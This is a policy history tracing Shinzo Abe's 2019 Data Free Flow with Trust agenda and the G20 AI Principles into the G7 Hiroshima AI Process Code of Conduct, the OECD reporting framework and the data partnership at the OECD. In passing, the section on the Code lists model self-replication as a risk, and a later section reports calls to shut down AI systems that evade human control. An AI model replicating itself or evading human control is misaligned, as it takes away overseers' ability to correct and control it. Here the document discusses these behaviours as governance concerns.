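# Shinzo Abe's 2019 AI and data agenda and its legacy in the Hiroshima AI Process and Data Free Flow with Trust

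## What Abe's government proposed in 2019

Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) is a Japanese proposal that data should cross borders freely under rules protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe took it to other governments in 2019, when Japan chaired the G20. That June, the G20 endorsed a short set of non-binding principles for "human-centred" artificial intelligence. The G7 took up both subjects in 2023, when Japan chaired it under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. It started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guidance for developers of advanced AI, and agreed to set up a partnership on data flows at the OECD. Commentators disagree about how much of the 2023 agenda came from the 2019 one.

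The G7 brings together seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Neither group can make binding law. A different country chairs each group every year and shapes its agenda and drafts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, writes common policy standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers binding trade rules, and its members normally decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement. Some members therefore sometimes negotiate among themselves, and much of the dispute at Osaka was about one such negotiation.

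### From Davos to Tokyo

Abe introduced Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a speech that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published as *Toward a New Era of "Hope-Driven Economy"* (2019). He chose data and climate change as his two subjects for the coming G20 summit in Osaka. He wanted people to remember Osaka as "the summit that started world-wide data governance", and he proposed a new "Osaka Track" for this work "under the roof of the WTO".

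Abe compared data to gasoline. When John D. Rockefeller was building Standard Oil, he said, nobody knew what to do with gasoline, and it ended up in the Cuyahoga River, where it caused fires. People took three or four decades to understand its value. Abe saw a similar lag with data. The internet came into mass use around 1995, but people did not realize that data was driving the economy until almost twenty years into the new century. In his view, trade negotiators had not caught up and still thought about goods, for which distances and borders matter.

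Abe then sorted data into two groups. He said personal data, data embodying intellectual property and national security intelligence needed careful protection, while useful anonymous data, such as medical, industrial and traffic data, should "see no borders, repeat, no borders". DFFT was for the second group, which he described as "non-personal data, needless to say".

That limit is easy to miss, and it makes the proposal narrower than its name suggests. It is also puzzling, because privacy is the most familiar reason for distrusting data flows, and anonymous data raises the fewest privacy problems. One possible explanation is that personal data already had its own channel. On the same day as the speech, the European Commission adopted its decision that Japan protects personal data adequately, which lets such data move from the EU to Japan without extra safeguards. Abe did not make this connection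 at Davos, so the explanation is an inference from the matching dates.

Two days later, also in Davos, 76 WTO members agreed to start negotiating rules on electronic commerce through the Joint Statement Initiative, which Japan, Australia and Singapore co-convened. This meant the Osaka Track could be linked to an actual negotiation.

Abe returned to the theme in Tokyo on 30 May, before an audience that included several Asian heads of government. In *A Japan Moving Forward, and the Future Being Built Together with Asia*, Abe (2019) again compared data with petroleum and predicted that it would matter as much or more. He argued that the benefits of data multiply when people connect it, so a single "closed-off room" causes losses across the whole network. This is an argument against data localisation (laws that keep data inside a country or restrict sending it abroad), though he did not use the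 term. He now described DFFT as an attempt to "allow the free flow of data under rules we can all count upon". He did not repeat the earlier restriction to non-personal data, but there was no announcement that the policy had changed.

He also linked the plan more closely to WTO reform. He said the organisation had failed to keep up with digitalisation and that the Osaka Track would help make it relevant again. He directly asked the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) for their support, but Indonesia, the largest of them, withheld it a month later.

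### Two declarations at Osaka

The summit met on 28 and 29 June and left two texts on data, with different signatories.

In the *Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019), which all G20 members adopted, the leaders agree that cross-border data flows raise productivity and innovation but create problems of privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security. They say that by continuing to address these problems, they can "further facilitate data free flow" and strengthen trust. They also say that "legal frameworks, both domestic and international, should be respected", and promise to encourage the "interoperability" of different frameworks, meaning that national rules should work together without becoming identical. No member commits to letting any particular kind of data move. The leaders "reaffirm the importance" of the WTO's Work Programme on electronic commerce, which dates from 1998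 and involves all WTO members, but only "note" the e-commerce negotiations of the Joint Statement Initiative.

The other text came out of a side event that Abe hosted on 28 June. In the *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan released, the leaders of 23 countries and the European Union launched the Osaka Track. They described it as a process showing their commitment to international policy discussions, including "international rule-making on trade-related aspects of electronic commerce at the WTO". They wanted a "high standard agreement" with as many WTO members as possible, and "substantial progress" by June 2020. (The talks took far longer: 66 members adopted interim arrangements for the resulting agreement on 28 March 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with Interim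 Arrangements* (2026).)

Every G20 member accepted Abe's phrase "data free flow with trust," but a smaller group accepted his process, the Osaka Track. The phrase appears in the leaders' declaration, whose data paragraphs do not mention the Osaka Track, while the digital economy declaration launches the Osaka Track without using the phrase.

Even sympathetic observers were unsure what the Osaka Track added to the WTO talks, as the technology-policy blog DisCo noted within days of the summit in *Japan, G20 Shine Spotlight on Digital Trade*. Toshiro Iijima of Japan's foreign ministry gave a fuller account that October, which Digital Watch's *Harnessing full potentials of data economy* (2019) records. He said the WTO talks were at the centre of the track, but Japan also wanted to build a common understanding among the negotiators, draw on the expertise of other organisations such as the OECD,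 and hold broader discussions of the digital economy.

### The refusals

Seventeen of the G20's twenty members and seven of the eight guest countries signed the digital economy declaration. Three members (India, Indonesia and South Africa) and one guest (Egypt) did not, based on a comparison of the signatories with the participants listed in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G20 Osaka Summit (Summary of Outcome)* (2019).

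India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, explained its objection on the day of the launch. Business Standard's *Data 'new form of wealth'* reports him arguing that governments should discuss data within the WTO and that any rules had to take account of developing countries' needs. Abe had placed his process under the WTO too, but India distinguished between two WTO channels. It wanted to use the 1998 Work Programme, in which all members take part, and regarded the Joint Statement Initiative as a private negotiation using the WTO's name. Gokhale presented his view as that of the BRICS countries generally, but Brazil, Russia and China all signed.

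India also had data localisation policies to defend. In April 2018, its central bank had told payment companies to store their payment data only in India. At the Osaka launch, Trump said the United States opposed data localisation.

Indonesian officials gave Anya milder reasons, reported in *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (2019). Agustaviano Sofjan of the foreign ministry wanted stronger language on privacy, so that countries with more advanced technology could not exploit Indonesians' personal data. Indonesia was still working on a data privacy bill. Rizal Affandi Lukman of the economic coordinating ministry said the government was still studying e-commerce requirements, including tax on cross-border transactions, and could not yet commit. Both presented the decision as an abstention. Sofjan pointed out that Indonesia had joined the leaders' declaration, which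 included language on DFFT.

The evidence for South Africa is less direct. Earlier that June, it had joined India in a WTO submission against renewing the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. Kanth (2019), in *South countries reject "Osaka Track" legitimising e-com pluri-talks*, reports that all three governments objected that the Osaka Track undermined decision by consensus. He also reports a wider fear among developing countries of losing the "policy space" to build their own digital industries. Kanth was writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group opposed to the talks, and his sources are unnamed participants. His account is consistent with India's public statements, but it is not a substitute for a statement from South Africa.

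Kanth also describes the clause on respecting domestic legal frameworks as a concession to China, India and South Africa. That may well be right, but G20 ministers had already agreed to the same clause at Tsukuba, three weeks before the summit.

The three refusals were not very surprising, since all three countries were already outside the e-commerce talks, as Palit (2019) observes in *India ducks Digital Trade Rules at G20*. He thought India had made a mistake, because it could have joined without being bound to accept the outcome, and it lost influence over the rules by staying away. He also notes that China signed but wanted more discussion before data flows entered the negotiations, so the signatures overstated the agreement on data flows, the issue Abe cared about.

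### The G20 AI Principles

The AI strand took shape at Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, where the G20's trade ministers and digital economy ministers met together for the first time. They attached the G20 AI Principles as an annex to the G20's *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019). The annex has five principles:

1. *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by extending human abilities and reducing inequality.
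2. *Human-centred values and fairness.* "AI actors", the OECD's term for those who build, deploy or run AI, should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
3. *Transparency and explainability.* People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
4. *Robustness, security and safety.* Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should manage risks continuously and keep data and decisions traceable.
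5. *Accountability.* AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for following the other principles.

The list came from the Recommendation on AI that the OECD had adopted only weeks before. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" a further set of recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and retraining workers. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

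The second principle gives "human-centred" a fairly definite meaning. It covers freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, and calls for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", meaning room for a person to decide. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia thus supported a text that refers to democratic values. Their support committed them to little, because the principles are not binding and no body checks compliance. At Osaka the leaders committed to "a human-centered approach to AI" and welcomed the principles, repeating that they were non-binding.

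In their own paragraphs, the ministers give the phrase a more economic emphasis. They link human-centred AI to investment, start-ups and adoption by small firms, and to a "human-centered future society", which they identify with Society 5.0.

Society 5.0 was Japan's name for the data-driven society it hoped to build, the successor to hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The government introduced it in its five-year science and technology plan of 2016. The Cabinet Office defined it as a "human-centered society" that would pursue economic growth and tackle social problems at the same time, by closely linking cyberspace and physical space. Yuko Harayama, who sat on the government's science and technology council, listed people at the core and participation by everyone among its features in the 2017 slides *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像* ("Japan's future society as seen in Society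 5.0"). The Japan Journal's *G20 Osaka Summit* credits Keidanren, the main business federation, with the idea.

In Japan, groups with different priorities could all use the phrase "human-centred". According to *Data Free Flow with Trust* (2024), an article in *Frontiers in Sociology* based on interviews with officials, business leaders and lawyers, the prime minister's office promoted Society 5.0 as an answer to problems such as ageing and rural decline. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and Keidanren put growth first, and legal scholars pressed for privacy rights. The AI Principles took "human-centred" from both the OECD, where it was a statement about rights, and Japan, where it described a vision of society.

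### Takamatsu, 2016

Japan began asking for international AI principles well before Davos. On 29 and 30 April 2016, it hosted the G7's ministers for information and communications technology at Takamatsu, their first such meeting in 21 years. Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, chaired the meeting. Her Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications distributed the one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which listed eight principles for developers of networked AI: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The proposal cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as models.

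Records differ on how far the G7 took this up. Tsuchiya (2018) recounts in slides that Takaichi proposed a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework and that the other countries agreed. The G7 (2016) ministers' joint declaration contains no such agreement. It mentions AI once, in a list with 5G and robotics, next to a promise to consider the social and economic effects of new technology. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' transcript of the *Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi said that the G7 should work with the OECD and others "to develop AI development principles", which is a chair's recommendation rather than a joint commitment. The other ministers probably agreed only to continue the discussion.

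In July 2017 the ministry's expert conference published draft guidelines for international discussion, now with nine principles (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Release of the Report 2017*, 2017). Transparency, security, safety, privacy and accountability reappear in the G20 text of 2019. Controllability by humans had its own heading in 2016 but is missing from the G20 text, where the nearest equivalent is the phrase about human determination. The overlap suggests influence, though any list of AI principles from those years would include several of these items.

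In the Takamatsu declaration, the ministers also backed the flow of information across borders and opposed data localisation that had no legitimate public policy justification. Abe gave this existing G7 position a name in 2019 and took it to a wider and less friendly audience.

### What was Abe's own

Abe personally promoted the data agenda. He made DFFT a centrepiece of his Davos and Tokyo speeches, hosted the launch of the Osaka Track and told the leaders there that rule-making on data flows was "an urgent task". Officials did much of the thinking behind the concept. *Data Free Flow with Trust* names Keita Nishiyama, a former director-general of METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau, as its "de facto architect" and says he meant it as common ground that even the United States and China could accept. This attribution is plausible but not settled, as it rests on that one article,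 for which Nishiyama was interviewed. Ministers and their negotiators produced the agreed G20 wording on DFFT, and the leaders at Osaka adopted the ministers' Tsukuba paragraph almost word for word.

Abe said much less about AI. At Davos he mentioned it once in connection with data, in a list with robotics and the internet of things, and in Tokyo he did not mention it. According to the foreign ministry's summary of the Osaka summit, he stressed that trust is essential in applying AI, with a reference to the G20 AI Principles. The Takamatsu record suggests that the communications ministry was the longer-standing sponsor of that work, and its minister in 2019, Masatoshi Ishida, was one of the three chairs at Tsukuba. The principles can fairly be called a product of Abe's government and his G20 presidency, but the evidence does not show that they were his idea.

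Abe resigned in September 2020, and Yoshihide Suga succeeded him. Kishida, who became prime minister in October 2021, had been Abe's foreign minister from 2012 to 2017, including at the time of the Takamatsu meeting. Taro Kono held that post in 2019 and was another of the Tsukuba chairs. Abe was assassinated in July 2022, ten months before the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima.

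## The Hiroshima AI Process and what it took from 2019

When the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, ChatGPT had been public for less than six months. Governments were still working out how to respond to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. Days before the summit, Kishida said he wanted to drive a "Hiroshima AI Process", according to Asia News Network's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*.

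### From a mandate to a code

The leaders gave the process a modest mandate. In their communiqué, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduces in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) ("G7 Hiroshima Summit"), they told ministers to set up a working group "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international public-private body, would help. The leaders suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and disinformation, but did not order a code of conduct. They also accepted that "approaches and policy instruments" might vary among members. The EU was then negotiating a binding AI Act, which made a single G7 rulebook unlikely.

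The OECD wrote a preparatory report in July and August, drawing on input from the working group. The G7 digital and technology ministers summarised it in their statement of 7 September (G7, 2023). Members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They saw opportunities in productivity, health care and climate. In the same statement, the ministers committed to a code of conduct for developers and listed ten draft principles.

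On 30 October, the leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on developers to commit to the Code. Both texts have the same eleven points, which the Code explains in more detail. The eleventh point, which was not in the September draft, concerns training data, personal data and intellectual property. Some other points were broader than in the draft. The first now covered safety measures throughout a system's life instead of only before deployment, and the fourth now included reporting incidents.

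The ministers completed the package on 1 December and called it the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts: the analysis of risks and opportunities, guiding principles for all AI actors, the Code of Conduct, and cooperation on practical projects. The October principles were for developers, while the December principles also apply to those who deploy and use AI. There are twelve December principles, according to *The Gender Code* (2025), a paper on gender in AI governance. The Government of Japan explains that they include a call for users to improve their digital literacy so that they can deal with risks such as disinformation.

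### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary. The G7 describes it as guidance for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

Actions 1, 2 and 6 are about safety and security. Under action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should test it at several points, particularly before release, and use independent outside testers as well as their own staff. One recommended method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Code names seven kinds of risk for developers to consider:

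- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*, such as AI making it easier for people, including non-state actors, to develop, acquire or use weapons.
- *Offensive cyber capabilities*, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though these can also have useful defensive applications.
- *Risks to health and safety*, including from systems that use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
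- *Self-replication*, meaning models making copies of themselves, or models training other models.
- *Societal risks and risks to individuals and communities*, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law.
- *Threats to democratic values and human rights*, including disinformation and harm to privacy.
- *Chain reactions* from a single event, with effects on up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

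Developers commit only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". The Code has no threshold at which a developer must hold back a model. Under the Code, nobody should develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but this prohibition is weaker because the G7 did not define "substantial".

Much of this list closely follows the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven American AI companies in July 2023. Both include the remark about defensive uses of cyber capabilities.

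Under action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and could pay outsiders to report flaws. Action 6 covers security against intruders and disloyal staff. It emphasizes protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

Actions 3, 4, 5 and 7 are about openness. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, including its limitations and red-teaming results (action 3). They should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers (action 4), and disclose their policies for managing risk (action 5). Action 7 covers content provenance, which means marking AI-generated material, for example with a watermark, so that people can tell which service or model made it.

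Actions 8 to 10 cover research on safety and other risks, the use of AI for problems such as climate change, health and education, and the development of international technical standards.

Action 11, on data, has the weakest language. Developers are "encouraged" to manage the quality of their training data and to respect privacy and copyright. Only the final reminder to comply with the law uses "should". This action is also the closest to the concerns behind DFFT, yet the Code does not mention DFFT or cross-border data flows.

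Matsuo Yutaka, who chaired Japan's AI Strategy Council, told the Government of Japan that it was "a great achievement" to include some specifics while building an international consensus. That praise seems fair for the risk list and the transparency reports, but less so for action 11.

### Comparison with the G20 AI Principles

The table sets the five principles of 2019 beside the eleven actions of 2023.

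| G20 AI Principle | Hiroshima actions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | 9 | Carries over, with climate, health and education as named priorities |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Introduction; bias also appears in 1, 3, 8 and 11 | Carries over mainly as a general statement, without labour rights or "capacity for human determination" |
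| Transparency and explainability | 3, part of 7 | Becomes a duty to publish reports on significant releases; people's ability to challenge harmful outcomes drops out |
| Robustness, security and safety | 1, 2, 6 | Becomes specific duties to test before release, monitor afterwards and protect model weights |
| Accountability | 4, 5 | Becomes specific duties to disclose risk policies and share information on incidents |
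| No counterpart among the five | Part of 7, 8, 10, part of 11 | Adds content provenance, safety research, technical standards and copyright |

The difference is clearest on transparency. Under the OECD's 2019 wording, quoted in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), AI actors "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems". A company could claim to meet that with almost any publication. Under action 3, an outsider can check whether a company published a report for a new model and whether the report includes red-teaming results.

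Testing before release is harder to classify. The G20 had already said that AI actors should manage risks continuously, and testing is an obvious way to do so. But the 2019 principles did not call for red-teaming or outside testers, and they did not address weapons or self-replication. It seems reasonable to call the duty to test an extension of the G20's risk-management principle and the list of specific dangers new.

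In Action 8, the G7 asked companies in 2023 to invest in safety research themselves, whereas in 2019 research funding had been among the recommendations to governments that the G20 merely noted.

The losses, such as the ability to challenge a harmful outcome, fall mostly on people affected by AI. The Code covers how developers should handle models, and it keeps explainability only as a research topic. *The Gender Code* also points out that neither the Guiding Principles nor the Code mentions gender, and the Code does not explicitly call for diversity in development teams.

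None of this shows that the Hiroshima process grew out of the Osaka summit. The G7 wrote the Code "to build on the existing OECD AI Principles", and the ministers' September statement also cites the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Neither of these texts mentions the G20 or Abe, nor does the leaders' October statement. Since the G20's principles came from the same OECD document, the G7's would resemble them even if nobody in 2023 had looked at the G20 version. Japan's particular achievement in 2019 was to win support for the OECD's principles from countries such as China and Russia, and the G7 did not need that support in 2023.

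After she became prime minister, Sanae Takaichi traced the Hiroshima AI Process to the 2016 G7 ministers' meeting. Her message to a March 2026 meeting of the process's supporters went straight from 2016 to 2023 and left out the 2019 G20 (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). She had a personal reason to start with the 2016 meeting, because she had chaired it.

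### Kishida's link to data flows

The most direct link between the AI and data agendas is a remark Kishida made at the summit's opening working lunch on 19 May 2023. According to the Cabinet Office's Japanese summary, he asked the other leaders to help set up an international framework soon to make DFFT concrete. He said this was also needed to build "human-centred, trustworthy AI" and promised that Japan would contribute funding. The framework became the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership at the OECD.

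The summary does not explain how freer data flows would make AI more human-centred. Kishida may have meant that developers need large amounts of reliable data from many countries, but that is a guess. His phrase combines the two slogans of 2019 and presents DFFT as a way to support AI, whereas Abe had promoted it mainly for trade and growth.

The other leaders did not adopt the connection in their joint communiqué, which covers AI in paragraph 38 and DFFT in paragraph 39. Neither paragraph mentions the other subject. According to METI's *ルールベースの国際通商システム* ("A rules-based international trade system"), Japan's communications minister chaired the AI discussion at the December meeting, its digital minister chaired the DFFT discussion, and the G7 ministers adopted a separate statement on each.

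Japan has continued to link DFFT to the Hiroshima process. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Takaichi said DFFT supports the "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" that the Hiroshima process was meant to build, according to *G7 Evian Summit* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### The Reporting Framework

At first, companies had no formal way to show that they followed the Code. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* noted in February 2024 that companies had not signed up to it, although they had signed up to national commitments. The G7 had promised monitoring tools, and in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, its ministers assigned that work to the OECD. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, according to a timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US civil-society group. The OECD opened the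 Reporting Framework to everyone on 7 February 2025.

The OECD published the first round in April 2025, with submissions from the 19 organisations listed in its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also took part, although the G7 wrote the Code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems".

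*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) gave the OECD's preliminary analysis of 20 submissions, covering subjects from risk management to content authentication. A later review by Bogen and colleagues, *Unmitigated?* (2026), which studied how the largest companies respond to AI risks, found the first-round answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. Interest also slowed, with total submissions reaching 25 by the end of 2025 and still at 25 in early May 2026.

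The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Organisations now answer according to their role, as model developers, application developers or deployers, and several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report.

By late November, about 20 of them had done so, judging by a comparison of the pledges with the OECD's public register. Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank had pledged but had no new report there yet, while Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi had reported although they were not on the list of pledges. The register had 35 new reports in all. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, had no reports in 2025 and nine in the batch the OECD published on 2 October. No Chinese organisation has reported in either year.

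The full analysis of these reports is late. The OECD had asked for submissions by 1 September 2026 to include them in its next review, but in November it moved the deadline to 15 January 2027. It announced the change in *Inside AI risk management*, the first of several blog posts on the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September.

The second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, gives early figures on the 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, and eight assess the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. Six of the 26 report no specific method for identifying these risks, which would have been hard to see from the old questionnaire. The figures are self-reported, and nobody has checked them against what the organisations do.

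### Are unchecked reports worth having?

The OECD states in its disclaimer that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. Taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the Code.

CAIDP, an official partner of the Hiroshima process, called the first reports "a meaningful step" in a June 2025 statement to the G7, but argued that voluntary commitments could not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It wanted governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, with clear prohibitions and a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control.

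*Unmitigated?* makes a narrower criticism of the questions. It credits version 2.0 with including questions about specific risk areas and about situations in which a system could pose intolerable risk. But a company could still describe its risk management process without naming any risk it faces or saying how it reduces that risk. The paper proposes that companies report against a fixed list of controls and say which risks each control addresses. The OECD could make this change without a new law.

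The OECD argues that the framework builds trust and helps good practices spread by making comparable information public. Salesforce, which has reported twice, sees the framework as a way to reduce fragmentation in AI governance, according to the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process).

In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter compare the Hiroshima framework with the EU's AI Act and the related code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Hiroshima framework is voluntary, unlike the EU regime, but its reports are public, they point out. They cite an exercise by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the framework's questions refer to matters that EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align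 strongly or partly. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse a good part of it in its Hiroshima report.

Publishing the answers helps because a journalist or former employee can contradict a public claim. But this works only if the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and many first-round answers apparently were not. Version 2.0 should help make answers more specific, though it does nothing about companies that choose not to report. CAIDP's argument for legislation is hard to rebut in their case.

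### The Friends Group

Japan also looked for support outside the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Friends Group for governments that support "the spirit" of the process. By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions, along with 38 partner organisations, including companies, international bodies and civil-society groups.

Thirty-four of the group's 66 members took part in its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine countries, including Japan, took part at ministerial level.

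The meeting produced an Action Plan of voluntary projects for the coming year (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Singapore and Japan will map the Code of Conduct against ASEAN's AI guide, and the World Bank and Japan will run courses for members. Other entries are already under way, such as Anthropic's website of safety information and Autodesk's free software for students. Companies and international organisations lead most of the projects. Of the 66 members, the plan lists only the governments of Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt as leaders.

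Egypt and Indonesia support the process, although both had stayed out of the Osaka Track. Indonesia took part in the Tokyo meeting at ministerial level. Their support is some evidence that Japan's AI diplomacy can reach countries that its data diplomacy did not. But the Friends Group also requires much less of them, because a member can support the process without changing any law, while the Osaka Track pointed towards binding trade rules on data.

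## Data rules from the WTO to the OECD

Japan spent seven years trying to turn Data Free Flow with Trust into trade law at the WTO. From 2021 it also worked through the G7 and the OECD, where officials and experts could address specific obstacles to data flows without first agreeing on binding rules. A trade agreement can forbid governments to block data, while the OECD work had the more modest aim of making differing national rules easier to work with.

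At a panel in December 2024, Maiko Meguro, director for international data strategy at Japan's Digital Agency, explained why trade law was not enough, according to Digital Watch's *WS #102 Harmonising approaches for data free flow with trust* (2024). When she started on DFFT in 2021, people liked to call data the oil of the 21st century, much as Abe had. She thought this was one-sided and too centred on trade. Personal data has economic value but also involves human rights. Data from a production line could help show whether a supplier follows labour or environmental rules, but it may also be a trade secret. Meguro expected such conflicts to arise constantly. She argued that if governments left them to courts and dispute panels, the companies that could afford a dispute would have the advantage.

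### From a Roadmap to a partnership

The G7 gave DFFT its first work programme in 2021, under the British presidency. The digital ministers said in their Roadmap (G7, 2021) that they were building on the Osaka Leaders' Declaration, and they chose four areas: data localisation, cooperation between regulators, government access to data held by companies, and data sharing in priority sectors such as health care. Their promises were mild. On localisation, they would gather evidence of its effects, but no member undertook to repeal a localisation law. They would also bring data protection authorities together, support an OECD group that was drafting principles on government access, and hold workshops on data sharing.

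Under Germany's presidency in 2022, the G7 ministers followed with an Action Plan. They kept the four areas and expressed interest in "data spaces", arrangements for organisations to share data voluntarily. They also wanted more analysis of standard contractual clauses, in which a recipient abroad promises to protect the data it receives. The plan also supported the WTO e-commerce talks, so the G7 did not see the expert work as a replacement for trade rules.

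The work on government access produced the clearest result. By April 2023 the OECD had a declaration setting out common privacy safeguards for when police or security agencies obtain personal data from companies. Progress was harder to see elsewhere. In *How the G7 Can Use "Data Free Flow With Trust"* (2023), Nigel Cory of ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, complained that leading digital countries still could not show what DFFT meant in practice.

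Japan responded by proposing a permanent body when it took the G7 chair in 2023. Taro Kono, by then digital minister, later gave the reasons in his essay *Data Free Flow with Trust*: the technology was changing quickly, policymakers needed technical experts in the discussion, and occasional meetings were not enough. The G7's digital ministers endorsed the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP) at Takasaki on 30 April. In an annex, they called the OECD "well-suited" to the task because of its existing work on data and privacy, which dates back to its 1980 guidelines (G7, 2023).

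The G7 leaders added their endorsement at Hiroshima on 20 May. In their communiqué (G7, 2023), they opposed "unjustified obstacles to the free flow of data" but distinguished these from their own measures for legitimate public policy, which left each member free to consider its own restrictions justified. They also wanted to "counter the influence of authoritarian approaches", whereas in 2019 Abe had sought and obtained China's and Russia's signatures for his data declaration.

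At Davos, Abe offered DFFT for non-personal data, but the G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership* (2023), which ministers attached to their 1 December statement, covers both "personal and non-personal data". It also credits Abe by name with the concept, which makes the written link to his 2019 agenda much firmer for data than for AI.

Much of the later work has been about personal data and privacy, but non-personal data, Abe's original subject, remained an issue. *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, an OECD study by López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025), identified 124 measures and judged that over half were likely to hinder trade.

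### When the IAP started

Official documents are inconsistent about when the IAP was established. On 1 December 2023, the G7 (2023) ministers welcomed "current discussions at the OECD to establish the IAP", so it did not exist yet. The Digital Agency's *IAP Structure Chart* (2023), dated 18 December, still listed the IAP's main component, the DFFT Expert Community, as "to be established under OECD".

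The Digital Agency later contradicted itself in *第3回国際データガバナンスアドバイザリー委員会 資料* (2026) ("Materials for the third meeting of the International Data Governance Advisory Committee"). One slide dates the OECD's approval of the IAP to December 2023, while another dates the Expert Community to December 2024. The second date is almost certainly an error. In May 2024 Kono was already referring to the community "launched last December", according to the agency's *Digital Minister Kono attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2024* (2024), and Ruhr University Bochum's *OECD Expert Community* announces that Mireia Paulo joined it in April 2024.

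Most likely, the G7 leaders endorsed the IAP in May 2023, the OECD approved it that December, and experts began work in the spring of 2024.

### Experts without powers

The IAP has two layers. Governments make the policy decisions in an OECD committee. The Expert Community works below it in project groups that include officials, data protection authorities, companies, academics, engineers and civil-society groups. These project groups "provide expert input" to the committee, according to the Digital Agency's *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)*, and can run joint projects with other international organisations. The OECD supplies the secretariat.

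Nobody in this structure can make a binding rule or order a government to let data cross its borders. Its funding is also unclear. At Hiroshima, Kishida had promised a Japanese contribution, but the G7's concept paper contains no budget and no pledge from any other member.

At the OECD's ministerial meeting in May 2024, which Japan chaired, Kono pressed for a better committee structure on data governance, and in separate meetings he discussed creating a new committee. The ministers agreed only to start discussing "possible options". A year later Kono's successor, Masaaki Taira, was still making the case, according to the Digital Agency's *Digital Minister Taira attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2025* (2025). The agency's slides of March 2026 still show the IAP reporting to the OECD's existing Digital Policy Committee.

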